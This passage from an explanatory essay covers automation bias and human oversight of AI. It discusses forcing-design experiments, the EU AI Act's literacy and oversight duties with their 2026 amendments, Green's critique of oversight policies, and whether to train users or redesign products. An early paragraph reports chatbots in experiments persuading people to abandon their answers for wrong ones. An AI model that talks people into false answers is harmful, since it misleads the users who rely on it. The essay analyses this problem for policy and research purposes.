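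The researchers also report that, on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. Both groups became much better at finding the ingredient to remove.

Deciding before seeing the advice may protect people less when the advice comes from a chatbot. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants had already answered each question, often with confidence, before the chatbot persuaded them to change their answer. In Shaw and Nave's study, people saw the chatbot only if they opened it, much like advice behind a button, and those who consulted it still adopted most of its wrong answers.

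### Two duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes duties to train users and to design products that people can oversee. Article 4, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. This duty has applied since 2 February 2025.

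An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced the AI Act's AI literacy duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Lawmakers kept the duty but weakened it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which was published on 24 July 2026 and is now in force. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The law no longer expects any specific level of literacy, the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The European Commission and national governments must help organisations, for instance by publishing practical examples.

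An employer could therefore meet the duty by running a course that teaches staff to define "hallucination" but does not change their habits. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A law firm in the EU that gives its lawyers a chatbot has a duty to support their AI literacy, but nobody has that duty towards a patient who asks a chatbot about a headache at home.

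Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and policing. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", known as automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since it did not stop people in the chatbot experiments from following bad advice.

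For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Detroit's new rules are stricter in that they require evidence other than a resemblance.

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments postponed many of them to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Many developers therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

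### Can people oversee a model?

Rules like Article 14 assume that a person can recognise a model's errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and related documents and argued that the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve each output. Others stress that officials may use their own judgement. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

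Research on automation has long found that people, including experts, defer to machines. Green argues that when people do overrule a machine, they usually make the decision worse. Police in London thought that matches from a live face recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override a model's recommendation to release a defendant, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green adds that oversight rules can themselves do harm, because they make a flawed model seem safe to adopt and shift the blame for its errors from the agency that bought it to the employee who uses it.

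Human oversight can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Its overseer rejects wrong and right answers at the same rates as participants in an experiment by Suresh and colleagues, 29% and about 10%. She corrects about 15 errors but overrules 95 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 87%. Her 110 interventions would look conscientious, and Green points out that some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with a model as a sign of meaningful oversight. Suresh's participants were untrained and saw a model that was wrong half of the time, so a professional with a better model might well do less damage.

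The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, one of Green's examples, fits his argument less well than it seemed to at the time. Green attributes the arrest solely to a face match, but the detective had also relied on a photo line-up.

The main reply to Green is that oversight can work if it is designed and tested properly. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that predicts which children are at risk of neglect. People also catch more errors when the software presents its advice differently, as in the forcing designs. An agency could test its staff by mixing cases with known wrong outputs into their work and counting how many wrong outputs they catch and how many right ones they overrule.

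Green would accept much of this. He does not want governments to drop human oversight or ban algorithms altogether. He proposes that an agency must first publish evidence that its form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions, and must then win public approval before using it. The disagreement is over cases without such evidence, in which Green would bar the agency from using the model. Article 14 requires a design that permits effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

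### Teaching users or changing products

The argument for teaching is that people use many models, most of which will never have a forcing design. Knowledge also seems to help somewhat. Participants in Suresh's experiment who knew more about machine learning were less easily misled, although they were also better at mathematics and logic. In the third experiment by Lai and colleagues, people who took a tutorial judged reviews better than people who didn't, whichever kind of highlighting they saw.

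However, getting better at a task does not necessarily help people resist a machine's errors. Green cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The explanatory videos in Suresh's experiment raised trust but did not, on the whole, help people reject wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than educating doctors about their biases did.

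This evidence favours changing products, but not every change helps. Developers have often added explanations to a model's output to help users spot its mistakes, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Forcing designs slow users down and can make them ignore good advice. Companies have little commercial reason to slow their users down unless a customer or a law requires it.

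Training may work better if it gives people a specific thing to do instead of a general understanding of models. A lawyer who opens every cited decision in a legal database will catch an invented one, even if she believes chatbots are search engines, because the database is an independent check. A nurse has no comparable check for a patient whose sepsis alarm never sounded, so no course on automation bias will enable her to identify the patients the model has missed.
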